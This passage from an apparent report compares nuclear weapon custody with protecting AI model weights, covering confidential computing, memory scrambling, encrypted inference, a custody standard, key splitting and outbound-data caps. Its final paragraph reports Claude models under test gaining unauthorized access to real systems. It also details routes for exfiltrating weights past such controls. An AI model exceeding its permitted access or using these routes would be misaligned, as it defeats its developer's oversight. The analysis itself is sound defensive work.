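*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

For illustration, suppose the risk is 1% for the copy at Los Alamos and 20% for all the copies serving customers, taken together. Then

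*P* = 1 − (0.99 × 0.80) = 0.208.

Eliminating the risk to the Los Alamos copy would reduce *P* only from 20.8% to 20%, while halving the risk to the customer-serving copies would reduce it to 10.9%. The percentages are invented, but *P* can never be lower than the risk to the least protected copy. Each additional copy with any risk of theft raises *P*, so even a very careful delivery leaves the model slightly more exposed than no delivery.

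An armed escort would matter more for an unreleased model kept in a single, heavily protected facility. The drives in transit could then be the easiest copy to steal, and guarding them would remove much of the total risk of theft. That benefit would last only if the developer protected every later copy to a similar standard, including any used to serve customers.

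## Confidential computing and the decrypted weights in accelerator memory

The copies of o3 that served OpenAI's customers were more exposed than the one in the briefcases because they were in constant use on connected machines. A developer can encrypt a stored model, lock the drives in a vault and keep the key elsewhere. To serve the model, though, the developer has to decrypt the weights and keep them readable for as long as the service runs, on machines that process requests from strangers.

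The owner of a nuclear weapon rarely has to choose between locking it away and benefiting from it. Deterrence depends on an adversary believing that the weapon would work if the president ordered its use, and a weapon can deter from inside a locked bunker. But an AI company that locked its model away would have no product.

### From the stored file to the first word

Serving a model starts with an encrypted file of its weights in storage. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular) and Claude's developer, Anthropic, assumes that an attacker may be able to copy this file. The copy is useless without the key, although a thief could keep it in the hope of stealing the key or breaking the cipher later. Encryption reduces the secret from a terabyte of weights to a key of typically 32 bytes, short enough to write on a slip of paper.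 The developer then has to control which machines receive the key.

A machine must first pass attestation, in which a chip provides a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running. As the machine starts, its hardware computes a hash of each program it loads and signs the results. On NVIDIA's accelerators, the signature depends on a private key that the manufacturer fuses into each chip and that no software can read, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. A verification service then compares the signed results with a list of approved values. This somewhat resembles the military's certification before use, except that a computer repeats it at every start. Attestation shows that the machine has loaded the approved program, but that program can still have flaws.

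In the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, the key then reaches the machine in four steps:

1. The program that will run the model creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and includes the public key in its attestation.
2. It sends the attestation to a key service, a separate system that holds the key to the weights.
3. The key service checks the attestation, encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends back the result.
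4. The program recovers the weights' key with its private key, which has never left protected memory.

Anyone relaying these messages sees only encrypted data. NVIDIA says attestation typically happens once, at startup, so a replica that has run for a month may not have had its identity checked since it started. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* calls for continuous verification instead.

Once the program has the key, it decrypts the weights. On NVIDIA hardware, it usually encrypts them again before sending them from the main processor to the accelerators, which decrypt them on arrival. A large model doesn't fit on one accelerator, so software divides the weights among several, which exchange partial results as they work.

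The model then writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token requires another pass through the model's layers, for which the accelerators have to read the weights from memory again. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives this repeated reading as a reason AI chips need such fast memory. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, but all the weights stay loaded because the next token may need a different fraction. The weights also remain readable between requests, because reloading a terabyte for each customer would be far too slow.

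### Readable weights on 8,000 chips

The one-terabyte model from the earlier examples needed at least 13 accelerators with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Newer chips hold more. NVIDIA's B200 has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, according to Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, so a server with eight of them has room for the model and for its users' conversations. Each chip holds

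10¹² bytes ÷ 8 = 125 × 10⁹ bytes = 125 gigabytes.

Suppose a popular service runs 1,000 replicas. Then

1,000 replicas × 8 accelerators = 8,000 accelerators,

and together they hold a petabyte of readable weights.

The model is split across eight chips in one server, and the same software controls them all, so whoever controls that server can collect every piece. Custodians sometimes divide a secret among several people so that no one can use it alone, but this split doesn't provide that protection.

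How much the number of replicas matters depends on the kind of attack. If each replica had an independent 0.01% chance of physical theft in a year, the chance of losing at least one would be

1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%.

The percentage is invented, but more server halls and more technicians give a spy more opportunities. Software attacks on the replicas are not independent, because all 1,000 probably run the same code. One flaw could expose all of them, so cutting the number of replicas to 100 would not help much.

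Accelerator memory is easier to guard than a warhead in one respect, because it loses its contents soon after losing power. A thief who steals a chip will probably find nothing on it. An attacker generally has to get the weights while the machine is running or very soon after it loses power.

### The Anthropic and Pattern Labs design

Confidential computing uses hardware to isolate data during processing so that the machine's operator cannot read it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic use it to build an enclave, a walled-off part of the computer and the only place where decrypted weights may exist. Software outside the enclave, including the operating system's kernel, cannot read the enclave's memory. The hardware also turns off debugging tools that could expose its contents. Outside programs start the enclave and carry messages through one narrow channel, but they handle the weights only in encrypted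 form.

In this design, a developer owns the model, a customer sends it data, and a cloud company owns the machines. The design keeps the weights from the customer, the cloud company and its staff. It also assumes that an attacker may fully control everything outside the enclave, including the network and the host machine. The physical equivalent would be a bunker that its guards can move, power and shut down but cannot enter.

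For the most dangerous models, the paper suggests that a developer might also deny its own staff direct access to the weights from the start of training. Under the nuclear principle of fewest people, a few trusted individuals still handle the weapon, whereas the number of people who can directly read the weights could in theory be zero.

People still write the program inside the enclave, and that program can read everything. The paper therefore recommends that the parties be able to inspect its source code. It also recommends a reproducible build, in which each party builds the program from the source code and checks that the results match. Without this check, someone who had compromised the build computer could add code to leak the weights, and the hardware would still attest to the altered program.

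The paper predicts that one well-designed enclave program will work for many models and need few changes. Such a program would suit nuclear-style certification, but the prediction may be optimistic. Asad and Grunseid reached their best speeds only by patching the software that serves the models. A company under pressure to cut costs will want to keep making such changes, and each one produces a new program that someone has to review.

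Security also depends on where the key service runs. The easiest option is the cloud company's own key service, but an attacker who took over the developer's cloud account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. The developer can instead run the service on its own machine, which it then has to connect and defend, or put it inside the enclave, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require. For especially risky models, the paper suggests keeping the key service offline by default and connecting it only when a machine needs to decrypt the weights. This comes closest to a vault and works well for a model that starts once a week, but a service that adds and removes replicas all day would need the key service online nearly all the time.

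The paper covers only the period when a model is answering requests. It excludes training, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings, although all of them need readable weights. It also excludes backups, while warning that an insecure one could defeat the whole scheme, and the connections between accelerators, which carry data whenever a model is split across several chips.

### What current hardware leaves open

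Lost speed used to be a good reason to avoid confidential computing, but it is now a weak one. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the confidential computing vendor Confidential.ai, ran the same models on the same eight-accelerator server with the protection on and off. Well-configured serving lost about 1 to 3% of its throughput, while poorly configured software lost 30 to 40%. Training on eight accelerators lost 10 to 13%. NVIDIA measured losses of 1 to 7.5% for a large model on its newer B300 chips. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results, but their findings are broadly consistent. Both measured only how much the protection slows the work, and Asad and Grunseid state that they did not test whether it keeps anyone out.

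One weakness is that the accelerator cannot protect itself. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* says that on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected environment on the main processor. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, confirm that the accelerators' confidential mode requires an Intel or AMD processor that also supports confidential computing.

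*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), an outside examination of NVIDIA's earlier H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, shows how the accelerator's security depends on the main processor. The protected environment on the processor holds the sensitive data before the accelerator does and has full authority to configure the accelerator. If an attacker breaks into that environment, the accelerator's protections no longer help. The paper cites a long series of flaws researchers have found in both the Intel and AMD versions. By the Department of Energy's test of independence, the processor and the accelerator therefore count as one barrier.

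The SL5 draft calls for accelerators that control their own isolation. Such a chip would block the host computer's access to its memory before decrypting anything, and nobody with control of the host could override the block. It would also run only signed code. An attacker might still combine several permitted operations to copy data out. The draft describes two possible remedies but leaves open whether they would work for ordinary training and serving. Hardware features like these take years to develop, and the draft also leaves open whether suitable chips will exist in time.

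Physical attack is the other large gap. The SL5 draft notes that commercial threat models exclude it. According to Gu and colleagues, NVIDIA's design tries to protect data on the connection between processor and accelerator, but not against someone who opens the chip package to probe its insides. They consider such an attack difficult and likely to ruin the chip. Leaving it out is sensible for an ordinary cloud customer, but the SL5 draft describes an operation with years to work and a budget of up to $1 billion, which could afford to ruin many chips while learning how to do it.

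The connections between accelerators are better protected than when Anthropic and Pattern Labs wrote their paper. Current Blackwell servers can encrypt traffic among up to eight accelerators, and NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* advertises the same protection for a whole rack of its newer Rubin chips. But on the B300, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host computer still runs the control software for the network that links the accelerators, so the protected environment has to rely on the host at least to stay connected.

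Outsiders also can't easily check any of this, because much of NVIDIA's system is proprietary. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it from patents and experiments. An AI company that buys accelerators has to take much more on trust than the US military does, since the military can insist on examining a weapon's design before certifying it.

### CloakLM and the weights in device memory

Confidential computing controls who may read an accelerator's memory, but it doesn't encrypt the contents. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) considers an attacker who gets around the access controls and captures raw data from the memory or from the connections leading to it. Standard software stores weights in long, orderly blocks and leaves them in place, which helps the attacker reassemble the model from the captured data.

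The CloakLM software breaks up this order by loading the model's layers in a random sequence and scattering the pieces of each layer around the accelerator's memory. It keeps a map of the pieces so that the model still runs normally, and it can reshuffle them later. It also fills spare capacity on the connection to the accelerator with harmless traffic, which slows down anyone trying to copy data through it.

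The researchers tested CloakLM on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. In the two configurations where they report the layout, the share of memory in orderly blocks fell from over 90% to under 3%. They found no measurable slowdown in the model's responses between shuffles. Loading took longer, by about 1.1 seconds per gigabyte, and each shuffle took 1.5 to 3 seconds. At that loading rate, a one-terabyte model would need

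1,000 gigabytes × 1.1 seconds per gigabyte = 1,100 seconds,

or about 18 extra minutes per replica, unless its accelerators could load in parallel. That might be a nuisance for a company that starts replicas to meet sudden demand.

The security results are encouraging but narrow. With the standard layout, the researchers could reconstruct up to 11 gigabytes of model from captured memory in about eight hours. With CloakLM, they could not reconstruct even 64 megabytes in the same time. However, the methods they tested rely on an orderly layout, and a capable state would look for methods that don't. The paper's standard for success is that recovering a model should take more effort than training an equivalent one, and an eight-hour test is far from showing that.

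Jain and colleagues describe their goal as "cost imposition, not secrecy". In the military's list of security functions, CloakLM provides delay. It also relies on a trustworthy host computer, since anyone who controls the host can find the map. Confidential computing is designed for a host that can't be trusted, so the two can work together. An attacker who reads the memory directly has got past the access controls but still has to put the pieces in order.

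### Computing on encrypted weights

All these difficulties come from the need to decrypt the weights. Homomorphic encryption could in principle remove that need, because it lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer. If it were fast enough, a developer could encrypt its weights once and never decrypt them on an accelerator, so data stolen from the accelerator's memory would be as useless to a thief as the stolen encrypted file.

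In 2025, Pattern Labs and Anthropic dismissed fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) in a footnote as too immature for serving AI models. It has since become much faster. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026), published in September, describes a system that ran an eight-billion-parameter model on a 128-token input with one H100. It was 4.51 times as fast as an earlier system that took 1,651.9 seconds, which works out to about 366 seconds. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds for a private prompt of the same length on the same model with one H100, and 25.3 seconds with eight.

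For comparison, without encryption an H100 has to read the model's 16 gigabytes of weights at least once, which takes

16 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.005 seconds.

Real systems don't quite reach that minimum, but the encrypted version on one chip takes almost 20,000 times as long. The 94.5 seconds covers only reading the prompt, not writing the full answer. If the time grew in proportion to model size, a trillion-parameter model would need more than three hours of H100 time to read the same short prompt. Memory is also a problem, as *Cerium* (2025) describes encrypted use of the eight-billion-parameter model as a terabyte-scale workload.

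More importantly, these systems encrypt the user's prompt to hide it from the company running the model, but leave the weights readable on the server. *AEGIS* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Encrypting the weights would require even more computation, because after the first step nearly every multiplication by a weight would involve two encrypted numbers. Multiplying two encrypted values takes substantially more computation than the other basic operations, according to *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026).

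Somebody would also have to hold the key that decrypts the answers. If the same key could decrypt the weights, a thief would again need only the encrypted file and this small key. Keeping the key on a few heavily guarded machines instead of thousands of accelerators would still be a real improvement. The computation required has fallen quickly enough that this approach may eventually become practical, but no developer could serve a leading model this way today.

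### Tamper protection without the vault

Until that changes, a developer has to protect readable weights where they are, and some nuclear methods suit this. The SL5 draft calls for tamper protection, like the active protection systems in some warheads, wherever an accelerator holds readable data, and suggests that the response to tampering could include erasing the data.

Erasure should be easier to accept for weights than for a warhead. A false alarm could ruin an expensive weapon that the military may need, but in an accelerator it interrupts only some customers until the developer reloads the weights from storage. AI data centers already cope with hardware failures every day and sometimes every hour, according to Guo and Tomlinson, so a few more restarts would not be unusual. Because the developer can reload the weights, it can set its tamper sensors to react to much weaker evidence than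 a weapon designer would tolerate. However, the erasure must finish before the attacker has read the memory, and it does not affect copies that have already left.

Layered barriers also carry over from nuclear custody, provided they fail for different reasons. A guarded building makes it harder to reach the chips that confidential computing cannot protect from physical attack. A limit on outbound data can still slow a thief who has broken into the enclave through a software flaw. Neither barrier depends on the main processor's protected environment.

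Locked storage, which protects nuclear material, can protect a model's weights only while the model is not running. A developer that needs a dangerous model for two hours a week could keep its file encrypted and the key service offline for the other 166 hours. A model that serves customers around the clock always has decrypted weights in accelerator memory, so locked storage protects only a spare copy.

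## The Weight Custody Manifest and the permissive action link

During the 1950s the United States began stationing nuclear weapons in Europe for its NATO allies to use in a war, and it later built locks into the weapons so that control of them would not depend on who held the airfield. AI developers now have a similar problem because some customers insist on running valuable models on machines the customers control. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard intended to make a lock travel with the weights.

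### A lock against allies

By 1960, allied aircraft in Europe stood on alert with American nuclear bombs. The United States formally kept custody, but at some bases this meant little more than a young American sentry with a rifle. Members of a congressional committee toured the bases and reported their alarm to the new president, John F. Kennedy, who halted the dispersal of weapons to allies. Sandia rushed to develop a coded electromechanical lock, the permissive action link, and in June 1962 Kennedy ordered it for nuclear weapons in NATO. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Bellovin (2004) says the lock had to stop enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and allies. He identifies allies as the original reason for it.

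The Joint Chiefs of Staff had argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. They had a point, since the lock would stop a soldier who lacked the code in wartime just as it would stop a thief. Its developers replaced an earlier, more restrictive-sounding name partly to placate the military.

According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of an older safety manual, the right code for a permissive action link only enables the prearming circuitry, which has to work before anyone can arm the weapon. The people holding the weapon normally don't have the code, so they can guard and move the weapon for years without being able to use it. For weapons that allied units would deliver, the manual also requires American custodians to hand over the weapon only after valid orders have arrived through both the NATO and the American chains of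 command.

A short code needs further protection, because someone alone with the weapon can keep guessing. A six-digit code has a million possibilities, and at one guess per second a thief could try them all in

10⁶ seconds ≈ 11.6 days.

Later locks therefore allow only a limited number of wrong tries. If the limit were ten, the thief's chance of success would be

10 ÷ 10⁶ = 0.00001,

or one in 100,000. (Both figures are only for illustration.) The Department of Defense's public handbook also describes a switch that locks up after a single wrong signal, but that is the stronglink, a safety device that keeps lightning and stray current away from the firing system.

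A thief who can't guess the code can try to cut the lock out. If it sat on the outer case, he could remove it and connect the wires behind it. The lock is instead deep inside the weapon, and Bellovin quotes a weapons designer who thought bypassing it should be like performing a tonsillectomy "while entering the patient from the wrong end". To reach it, the thief has to take apart a device full of high explosive, probably without drawings, and an active protection system may wreck the essential components while he works.

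How the locks do this is secret. research!rsc's *Permissive Access Links* (2008), a programmer's note on Bellovin's talk, describes the talk as speculation. The simplest lock would be a switch in a circuit, which a thief could wire around once he reached it. A stronger lock would make the code supply information the weapon needs to work, so that cutting out the lock would leave the weapon incomplete, just as encrypted weights in storage are unusable without the key.

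The 1996 manual says only that the locks "delay" unauthorized acts. Delay is very useful for a stolen warhead, because the government would be searching for it while the thief tried to get past the locks.

### What the manifest records

Imran Siddique, OPAQUE's chief platform officer, describes the new Weight Custody Manifest standard in *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an article on the website of the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. The manifest is a signed document that identifies a set of weights and states the conditions for unlocking them. It lists the measurements, or hashes, of the approved serving software and the evidence the hardware must provide. Two parties sign it: the builder, who developed the model, and the custodian, who runs the service that releases the key. The builder can also link the manifest to a separate signature showing where the weights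 came from.

The manifest's purpose is close to Kennedy's. Other confidential computing products protect a customer's data from the company supplying the model, but Siddique told Help Net Security that the manifest "protects the model from the customer". The outlet's report, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), mentions customers who want models on sovereign clouds, which keep computing within a country's legal borders. Without a technical control, a builder whose weights are on such a system can rely only on its contract.

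The key exchange resembles the one in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design, except that the custodian's key broker replaces the key service. The broker first sends a challenge, a random value that works only once. The processor's attestation must include this value, as must the accelerator's if the manifest requires one, so that an attacker can't replay an old attestation. The broker then checks that the manufacturer hasn't revoked any of the certificates and that the software's measurement is on the approved list.

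The broker also needs to know in advance which manifest to trust. Otherwise an attacker could write one that approves his own software and sign it with his own keys.

When a check fails, the broker sends no key. In his example, Siddique changed the measurement to represent a modified program, and the broker refused because the new value was not among the accepted ones. The requester still has the encrypted file and can ask again.

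A limit on tries would do little for an encrypted file. A warhead's lock has a mechanism that can count wrong codes, but a thief can copy a file and test keys on his own computers, where nothing counts them. The protection has to come from the length of the key. A 32-byte key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, or about 1.2 × 10⁷⁷. At a billion billion guesses per second, trying them all would take

1.2 × 10⁷⁷ ÷ 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁵⁹ seconds,

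which is more than 10⁵¹ years. While it is closed, this lock is probably better than the one in a warhead, since the thief has nothing to take apart.

The broker's approval also expires, so the program must renew it at set intervals or stop serving and wipe its key. The operator's software must also clear the decrypted weights from the accelerators, because wiping the key does not remove them. Siddique cautions that a change of state in a Python program does not prove that a production machine has erased its memory.

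Expiry brings back the Joint Chiefs' objection, because an honest customer loses the model if the broker is down for longer than the renewal interval. A closed network also cuts programs off from any outside broker. For a program on Venado, somebody inside Los Alamos would have to run the broker, and OpenAI would have to trust that person with the key. The scheme therefore depends as much on the custodian's independence from the customer as on the cryptography.

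### A demonstration without chips

OPAQUE released the standard as a developer preview that includes a pre-1.0 specification, a software kit and 91 tests. Anyone can run the public demonstration, but it doesn't use protected hardware or load model weights. Pogorelec reports that the broker and the program requesting the key run in the same ordinary Python process, with synthetic evidence in place of a chip's attestation and a placeholder in place of the key.

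All 91 tests pass. They cover the signatures on manifests, the decision to release a key, custody while the model runs, and the lineage of models derived from the original. They use made-up certificates in place of the chip manufacturers' and skip the cryptographic checks on accelerators. Passing therefore shows that the software follows its own rules, but not that a particular machine keeps the weights secret.

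OPAQUE says it has also run the exchange on an NVIDIA H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers hosted by Microsoft and Google. Two independent builds of the software kit gave identical output across 5,948 files, according to OPAQUE, but a flaw in the source code would appear in both.

No independent security assessment of the standard appears to be public. Pogorelec's report is useful outside coverage, but it is journalism, not an attempt to break the system. Siddique's Agentic AI Foundation article is the vendor's own account, which describes the test results as a self-test, "not independent certification". An AI developer considering the standard would want someone with no stake in it to attack a working deployment.

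Such an attacker would probably start with the chips. A signature made with a key extracted from a genuine chip looks the same as one made by the chip itself. A dishonest customer could use an extracted key to sign a false statement that an ordinary computer was an approved enclave, and the broker would send the model's key to that computer. OPAQUE acknowledges that physical attacks on confidential computing hardware are real and refers readers to the research on them. This weakness is a particular problem for a standard meant to protect a model from the customer, because a customer who owns the machines can work on the chips unsupervised for as long as he likes, whereas the NATO bases had at least a sentry.

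Approved software can also leak the weights. If a program on the list has a function that exports them, the machine will still pass attestation, because attestation confirms that the machine is running exactly that program.

### What one success gives a thief

Suppose a thief gets past a permissive action link. He has one usable warhead. He may have learned how to open others of the same type, but he would have to steal each of them from behind its own guards and then do the work again. If stealing and unlocking one weapon costs *c*, then *N* weapons cost roughly

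*N* × *c*.

For weights, the thief has to win only once. If defeating the lock costs *c* and making another copy costs *d*, then *N* usable copies cost

*c* + *N* × *d*,

and *d* is little more than the price of disk space. The cost per copy falls towards *d* as the number grows. Using a warhead also destroys it, whereas a thief can run the same weights indefinitely.

The lock does not carry over to the copies because it was never part of the weights. The manifest, the broker and the protected hardware all control access to a key. Once decrypted, the weights are a list of numbers that any suitable software can run without the broker's authorization. The stolen file is then like openly available weights, which, as Bengio and Hadfield-Menell observe, people can modify arbitrarily, use without oversight and spread irreversibly.

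One research program aims to change this by building the control into the distributed model. *Reclaiming "Open AI"* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proposes models that are open access, "yet monetizable and loyal". Users would run the model on their own computers, but it would give useful results only with the owner's authorization. This would be much closer to a lock deep inside a warhead, because any copy of the model would include the lock.

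The user controls the computer, so if the model consists of ordinary weights plus a routine that checks for permission, he can delete the routine. If the owner scrambles the weights so that only an authorized program can use them, the user can watch that program run and try to record the unscrambled values. Hardware could prevent him from watching, but then the security again depends on the chip. The encrypted computation described earlier would solve this by keeping the weights hidden throughout, but it is still far too slow for a leading model. Developers therefore can't yet rely on controls built into the model to prevent unauthorized use.

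### Keeping the key

Use control still works on encrypted copies, no matter how many a spy makes, as long as he cannot get the key. The owner can even disable copies it cannot find by destroying every copy of the key that decrypts them. This is the closest equivalent weights have to a command disablement system, and it is better in one respect because it disables all the encrypted copies at once. The owner first needs to encrypt a copy for itself under a different key, or it will lose the model too.

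Recoding a warhead's lock disables the old code, but re-encrypting model weights under a new key does not change a copy that has already been stolen. That copy is still encrypted under the old key. If the old key survives in a forgotten backup, the thief could find it and decrypt the stolen weights for as long as that backup exists.

Revocation has a similar limit. If the broker refuses to renew a customer's authorization, a properly built system will stop when the current one expires. With a one-hour renewal interval, the customer may keep running the model for up to an hour, while copying a terabyte at a gigabyte per second takes about 17 minutes. Revocation therefore works well for ending an arrangement with a customer who has kept the weights inside the enclave, but it has no effect on a copy that has already left in readable form.

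A developer can also split the key so that no single holder can use it. The two signatures on a Weight Custody Manifest show that the builder and the custodian agreed on the conditions, but they don't split the key, and a thief can still steal a complete key from a broker that holds one.

Adi Shamir published the standard method of splitting a key in 1979. To let any two of three people recover a secret number *s*, someone chooses a random number *a* and calculates

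*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a* × *x*.

The three people receive *f*(1), *f*(2) and *f*(3), points on a straight line. If *s* is 5 and *a* is 3, their shares are 8, 11 and 14. Anyone with the first two shares can see that the line rises by 3 at each step, so its value at zero is 8 − 3 = 5. A person with only one share learns nothing about *s*, because a line through that point can have any value at zero. Real systems make this exactly true by doing the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number. To require more holders, the scheme uses a curve that takes more points to determine.

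Splitting a key works well when people rarely need it, as with the key to a backup or to a dangerous model that runs two hours a week. The holders can work for different organizations, much as the orders for a NATO weapon had to come through two chains of command. They should combine their shares only inside an enclave, since anyone who sees the reassembled key no longer needs the holders. A service that starts replicas all day can't wait for people to bring their shares, so the holders would have to be programs on separate systems. A thief would then have to break into enough of those systems to rebuild the key, or find one request that they would all approve automatically.

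## Anthropic's limits on outbound data

A developer has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, so a thief may reach the readable copy even if the developer guards its keys carefully. The thief then has to move the file to their own computer. An egress limit slows this step by capping how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

The limit works only because the weights file is large, and nuclear custody has no close counterpart. A warhead is heavy, but a thief with a truck could take all of it at once. The nearest comparison is with plutonium in a processing plant, which an employee could steal a few grams at a time. Inspectors plan for that kind of theft and look for it by measuring the plutonium that is left. Copying a file leaves the original intact, so a developer has to monitor outbound data instead. The developer has one advantage, because a thief who gets only half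 of the file probably can't run it.

### From preliminary limits to isolated networks

Anthropic announced its egress limits in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), its name for a stricter set of protections against misuse and theft. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a few of the more than 100 new security controls, starting with the egress limits. Many of the other controls, such as requiring a second person to authorize access to weights, followed the practice of other security-conscious organizations. Anthropic considered the egress limits "a more unique, experimental control" and called the first version preliminary.

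A thief sending out a very large file has to use an unusual amount of bandwidth, which security systems can detect and block. In its shorter announcement, Anthropic said it eventually expected to set its bandwidth limits so low that removing the weights before anyone noticed would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems. The work had also forced the company to find out what data was leaving its systems. This may have been the larger benefit at first, because a company needs to know what its normal traffic is before it can set a sensible limit.

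ASL-3 does not cover state programs that specifically target Anthropic, or insiders who can get access to the systems that process weights. State programs are also the attackers most likely to be patient enough to steal weights slowly.

Anthropic's later accounts show progress but give few details. In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said only that the limits made removing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a company-wide security push that had begun in April. The company had set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and had reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that contain weights or customer data. Blocking by default determines which outbound connections can exist, and a rate limit controls how much data can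 pass through them. A rate limit is much easier to enforce on a few known connections than on thousands of forgotten ones.

Anthropic still listed the egress limits among ten protections for weights in its next Risk Report, published in mid-August, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without showing which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the egress limits have a known weakness. The company also acknowledged that neither it nor any other leading developer could yet stop the most capable state attackers.

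Anthropic's most recent account of its limits on outbound data is in its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026. In 2025 the company had described these limits as a step towards air-gapped networks, which have no outside connection. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future". It had put less effort into the physical security that those environments would also need.

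An isolated system that answers requests still needs a way to receive them. Anthropic's *Previous goals*, an archive of earlier versions of the roadmap, mentions "green lines" for limited remote connections. Each would need its own egress limit. Anthropic has not published the rates it allows, so it is hard to judge how close it has come to the limits it hoped for in 2025.

### How long a theft would take

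The time *T* needed to remove a model is its size *S* divided by the permitted rate *R*:

*T* = *S* ÷ *R*.

Network speeds are usually in bits per second, and a byte is eight bits, so a one-terabyte model is 8 × 10¹² bits. At one gigabit per second, removing it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁹ = 8,000 seconds ≈ 2.2 hours.

At one megabit per second, it takes

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 8,000,000 seconds ≈ 93 days.

At the faster rate, a thief could start after the security team went home and finish well before it came back. At the slower rate, he would have to keep his access for three months. A three-terabyte model would take three times as long at either rate.

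Compressing the file would shorten these times considerably. In January 2026, Brown, Rivera and colleagues found in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut the 93 days to between 22 hours and six days.

A long transfer helps the developer because it gives the security team more chances to notice. Suppose, as Brown and colleagues do, that the team has a fixed chance *p* of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing undetected after *T* days is then

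(1 − *p*)ᵀ.

With a 2% daily chance of detection (an invented figure), he would almost certainly succeed in a 2.2-hour theft, but his chance over 93 days would be

0.98⁹³ ≈ 15%.

In practice the daily chance of detection isn't fixed, because a patient thief can send less data each day to attract less attention. It could also be close to zero if nobody checks the alerts, just as nobody at Minot checked the database.

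The formula applies only to connections that have a cap, and a developer sometimes has to move the weights itself. The February Risk Report lists Amazon's and Google's cloud services among the places where customers can use Claude, so Anthropic presumably delivers complete copies to data centers it doesn't run. At one megabit per second, each delivery would take months, so the company must have either a faster route or an exception to the limit, and a thief would look for it too. In 2025 Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its controls as continuing work. It also required outside partners to have equivalent security. Its published examples include access approval, audit logs and penetration testing but not egress limits, though the list may not be complete.

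Someone who can plug a portable drive into the right machine doesn't need the network at all.

### The traffic of a public product

If nobody outside needed to use a model, its developer could set the limit close to zero. A public service has to send out every answer its customers ask for. Suppose it produces a million tokens per second, at two bytes each:

10⁶ tokens per second × 2 bytes = 2 × 10⁶ bytes per second.

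That is only 16 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections. But a terabyte at this rate takes

10¹² ÷ (2 × 10⁶) = 500,000 seconds ≈ 5.8 days.

A million tokens per second is a realistic rate. Sam Altman wrote in February 2024 that OpenAI was generating about 100 billion words a day, which is nearly 1.2 million words per second. Two bytes per token is a low estimate, since English text usually takes about four. At a million tokens per second and four bytes per token, a service would send a terabyte of uncompressed text in under three days, and images and speech take up far more space.

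Any cap that allows a popular service's normal traffic also allows someone to remove the model within a week. The cap restricts how much data leaves but not what the data contains, so by itself it cannot stop a thief from slowly sending out pieces of the weights disguised as ordinary answers.

The thief couldn't use the whole allowance, however, because customers would notice if their answers stopped arriving. If he could take only 1% of the traffic without anyone noticing, the theft would need

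500,000 seconds ÷ 0.01 = 50 million seconds ≈ 579 days.

So the cap is still useful if the developer has some other way to keep the thief's share of the traffic small. Dividing the service among several data centers, each with its own cap, also helps. With ten equal sites, a thief in one has a tenth of the traffic to hide in and needs ten times as long to copy the weights. But if he finds a flaw in software that all ten sites run, he can take a different part of the weights from each and finish as quickly as he would have from a single undivided site.

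To keep a thief's share of outbound data small, the developer has to check what it is sending. Anthropic has built a prototype of what it calls inference verification, which runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. The prototype was meant to detect whether anyone had tampered with a model or replaced it, but the same check should also make it harder to disguise stolen data as model output. Brown and colleagues cite earlier research that studied inference verification for this purpose, combined with limits on uploads.

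There is little evidence so far that this works in practice. While developing the prototype, Anthropic began cryptographically signing all its internal token traffic, which has caught one rare and harmless fault. Anthropic has not published a test against someone trying to smuggle out weights.

### The SL5 draft's hardware cap

A limit that exists only as a software setting can fail if someone sets it incorrectly. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models under test gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. The models had reached the internet because someone had misconfigured an outside organization's test environment, so they did not need to break out of it. Nobody stole any weights, but the same kind of mistake could leave an egress limit switched off.

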